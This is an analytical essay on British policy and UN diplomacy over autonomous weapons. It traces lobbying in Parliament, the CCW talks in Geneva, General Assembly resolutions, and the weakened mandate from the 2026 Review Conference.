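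In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement at UN talks in New York that described the CCW as the world's best opportunity to make progress. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* interprets this as an attempt to stop states discussing the subject outside Geneva, where the CCW meets. Article 36 is a campaigning organisation and cannot know Britain's motive, but what Britain did that September supports its interpretation. In Geneva, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared that the CCW's draft text was ready for negotiations. Britain did not join them, although the proposal was to negotiate in the forum it preferred.

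The government remained interested in the talks. In a working paper for the CCW, the United Kingdom (2025) called them "constructive and detailed". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Britain was among the ten or so countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session.

Public pressure in Britain was slight before the decisive conference. In October 2026 Andy Bailey, who had no stated link to the coalition, petitioned Parliament for a treaty (*Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*). The petition needed 10,000 signatures for a government response and had 212 by early November. When the CCW's members agreed later that month only to keep talking, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms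 producers such as the United States and Russia. Britain did not block the agreement, but that is little evidence of whether it wanted a stronger one.

### How much the lobbying changed

The campaign's most plausible success is the adoption of the word "meaningful" in British policy between November 2021 and the summer of 2022. The letter to Wallace, Browne's amendment and the foreign secretary's appearance in the Commons all fell in that period. But the MoD was also writing its first AI strategy and needed language that other governments would recognise, and diplomats in Geneva had been discussing meaningful human control for years. The campaign could also influence the department through Richard Moyes, who sat on the MoD's advisory panel on AI ethics while coordinating the global campaign. Public records do not show how much each of these influences contributed.

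The 2023 paper used the ordinary definition that the Lords committee and UNA-UK had wanted five years earlier. The Americans are a likelier cause of this than either of them, because they submitted the paper and because British ministers refused to adopt an official definition at home a few months later.

At the UN, Britain also acted more in line with its allies than with the campaign's requests. Britain endorsed the joint statement of 2022, as did the United States and other NATO members. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States put their names to the American paper of 2023, and none of them was among the 42 countries that called for negotiations in 2025. These are only a few decisions, and the governments may simply have shared the same military interests. But if British lobbying had been the main influence, Britain would probably have broken with that group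 at least once.

The lobbying had its clearest effect in Parliament. UNA-UK counted more than 20 parliamentary questions and 10 oral interventions over about two years, and peers cited the coalition's work in debates. As a result, ministers had to explain their position more often and in more detail, but they continued to say that existing law was sufficient and that the CCW was the right forum for discussion.

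Minor called the first of these a "holding pattern". She told the Lords that earlier British governments had taken a similar position on other weapons, then changed it once other states started negotiating new law. If she is right, the campaign was more likely to change Britain's position by helping to start negotiations elsewhere than by sending ministers more letters.

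## Campaigning at the United Nations, from Geneva to the General Assembly

If Minor was right that Britain tends to change its position once other states start negotiating, the campaign needed a forum where negotiations could start. It first tried the CCW in Geneva, and from 2023 it also tried the General Assembly in New York.

### How the two forums work

CCW members add a protocol to the treaty for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. They have adopted five, so one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 members can block an agreement, as the Associated Press noted.

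A protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so a state does not need this power to protect itself. Russia or the United States could stay out and let other states adopt one. By objecting, they stop those states from adopting a protocol and prevent the stigma that campaigners hope would influence non-members.

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. All can take part in its First Committee, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee* explains. The committee votes on a draft resolution in the autumn and the full Assembly votes some weeks later, so each resolution has two vote totals. The resolutions do not bind states, but they can request a report, convene a meeting or open negotiations on a treaty.

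The Arms Trade Treaty, which Donaldson wrote about in 2014, went through both consensus negotiations and a vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The drawback of voting is that outvoted states can stay out of the talks and the treaty. The Assembly opened talks in 2017 on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined the treaty since.

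### Geneva, 2014 to 2021

By August 2018, after four years of talks in Geneva, most of the states at the expert group's meetings wanted to negotiate new law, and Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to do so. A few states refused, including Russia, the United States and Britain. British campaigners were asking for a complete ban at the time. In 2019 the group produced eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

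The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and the one in December 2021 was the next real opportunity. This time the British coalition asked ministers to support a specific draft mandate to negotiate. The global campaign counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument. The magazine Fortune (2021) listed Britain among the opponents, alongside the United States, Russia, India and Israel. The conference agreed only to hold more meetings the following year, with no specific goal.

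Donaldson told the news service In Depth News that the outcome was "tone deaf" and that the states blocking new rules were the ones developing the weapons. "The limits of the CCW as a forum have been laid bare," he said, in comments reprinted in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*. He cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that states could make progress outside the UN. He expected the majority to start work on a treaty in 2022.

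The campaign had some grounds for optimism, since ministers in Austria and New Zealand had called for new law and the incoming German and Norwegian governments had promised action. But for the earlier treaties, Canada had been prepared to convene negotiations on landmines without the major powers, and Norway had been prepared to do the same on cluster munitions. No government did this for autonomous weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably made European governments more reluctant to restrict new weapons.

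Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) had identified a stand-alone process and the General Assembly as two alternatives to the CCW. Donaldson's comment pointed to a stand-alone process, and by 2024 he was writing about the General Assembly.

### Donaldson's case for the General Assembly

The campaign's move to New York began while Donaldson was leaving UNA-UK or soon after. In Geneva, Russia was using the consensus rule to block almost anything beyond a few days of talks a year, according to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*. WILPF UK (2023) argued for the General Assembly because more states could take part. More than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW. They can attend as observers but have no say in its decisions.

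The First Committee approved the first resolution on 1 November 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023), and the full Assembly adopted it in December with 152 votes in favour. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them, according to an essay by SIPRI.

In 2024 governments were also drafting the Pact for the Future for a UN summit that September. Guterres wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the pact gave national leaders a chance to endorse that aim. On 9 August Donaldson published "Summit of the Future falters on autonomous weapons" in Spoiler Alert. According to its subtitle, negotiators had weakened the language on these weapons and attention was turning to the General Assembly. He was more hopeful about the summit as a whole in an opinion article for Devex. Its introduction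 said time was short but progress might be possible if states collaborated in new ways.

World leaders adopted the pact on 22 September. Donaldson's article that day, "Five things to check out in the Pact for the Future", described a "precarious path" to adoption in its subtitle. Russia had proposed a last-minute amendment, which the Assembly voted not to consider. Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* reported that the pact told states to advance their discussions on autonomous weapons with urgency. The pact did not commit them to a treaty.

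Donaldson gave his most direct advice on 4 October, as the First Committee was starting its annual session, in "Can states mobilise in the General Assembly to regulate autonomous weapons?" According to the subtitle, states that wanted new rules had to "use their numbers" to find a way to a treaty. This makes sense because a large majority can win any vote in New York, while a single objection can block it in Geneva.

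### What the majority did with its numbers

A month later, on 5 November 2024, the First Committee adopted a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The resolution set up two days of talks in New York, open to all UN members. States that did not want discussions outside the CCW could not veto the resolution, but they could negotiate its wording. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* attributed the short length of the talks to a "concerted push" by these states.

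Officials from 96 countries attended the talks on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) took this as a sign of growing momentum, although about half the UN's members did not attend. Stop Killer Robots then urged states to meet again in New York and to prepare a resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty.

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution was more ambitious than the one before, but it directed states back to Geneva, calling on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The First Committee had approved the text on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

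On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

These votes bear out part of Donaldson's advice. Support in the committee stayed between 156 and 163 votes for three years while the request grew from a two-day meeting to actual negotiations, so supporters had enough votes to pass stronger texts. But the resolutions made these requests of the CCW, where the objectors kept their veto, and none of the four opened treaty negotiations in the Assembly itself. Winning 163 votes also does not mean that 163 states would negotiate in New York. Britain, for example, voted for the first resolution and still preferred the CCW.

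### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished three years of work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) called its final report "significantly watered down" but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. The group's chair removed one paragraph after a dispute over a single word. In a transcript published by the United Nations, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

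The Review Conference in November had to decide what the experts would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee handling the issue, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, which would take a year longer but allow five more days of negotiations. Both proposals specified a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

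On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. NPR reported that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while Israel, Russia and the United States were opposed.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for Spoiler Alert, which is published by the advocacy group Lex International, and much of the bargaining took place in private. Reuters' shorter account also describes hours of argument over a few words and a result weakened by Russia's opposition. In Løvold's account, the experts' proposed task changed as follows.

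| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate", a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Agree on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
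| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold reported that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final text gives the experts until 2028 and leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the long argument over it suggests. UN mandates often use "elaborate" for drafting a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself persuaded the General Assembly, over Western objections, to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because without those words the experts could spend two years on voluntary guidelines and still fulfil their mandate.

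The wording allows very different readings. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument", in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a treaty, called the outcome an "empty agreement". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

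Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that any mandate aimed at less than a protocol would waste resources and that states should reject it. The treaty's supporters could have done so, since the consensus rule gave them a veto too. But the expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so a refusal could have left them with no formal talks. This gave the objectors an advantage, because they could accept a breakdown more easily than the states that wanted rules. In 2025, Article 36 had considered it "bordering on likely" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument.

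### Whether to leave the CCW

At a meeting recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weopon Systems* (2024), a colleague of the expert group's Dutch chair gave the usual argument for staying with the CCW. The CCW includes the large military powers, which makes agreement difficult but would make any rules more effective. A treaty joined only by states without advanced weapons would restrict very few of those weapons.

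The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) treats the outcome in Geneva as reason enough to leave. In it, Tegmark implored frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that these states would have to look elsewhere. Frustration with the CCW had earlier led governments to negotiate the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster-munitions treaty outside it, and Donaldson cited both as precedents in 2021. Russia, China and the United States have joined neither, but most other states, including Britain, gave up landmines, and more than a hundred joined the cluster-munitions treaty.

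These precedents have become less encouraging. Spoiler Alert covered Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster-munitions treaty in 2024 and announcements by several European countries in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to give up. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, observed that few states will prohibit capabilities they see as the future of warfare. The two-tier approach partly addresses this because it would let states keep many of these weapons under limits.

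The case for staying in Geneva depends on the military powers eventually agreeing to something, and the evidence that they will is poor. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign even a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. The same article quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations warning that talks on binding rules could become disconnected from what is happening on the battlefield. That risk exists in both forums, but if the major powers are unlikely to accept binding rules anywhere, their presence in Geneva is a weak reason to let them decide whether other states may have a treaty.

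States could also use both forums, so that the experts keep working in Geneva while the Assembly opens negotiations in New York. The new mandate makes this harder politically, because governments that dislike the idea can now say they are waiting for the result in 2028. The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules in November make up just over half the UN's membership, normally enough to win an Assembly vote if they all vote together. Some of them would first have to propose the talks, and the First Committee's next regular session is in October 2027.
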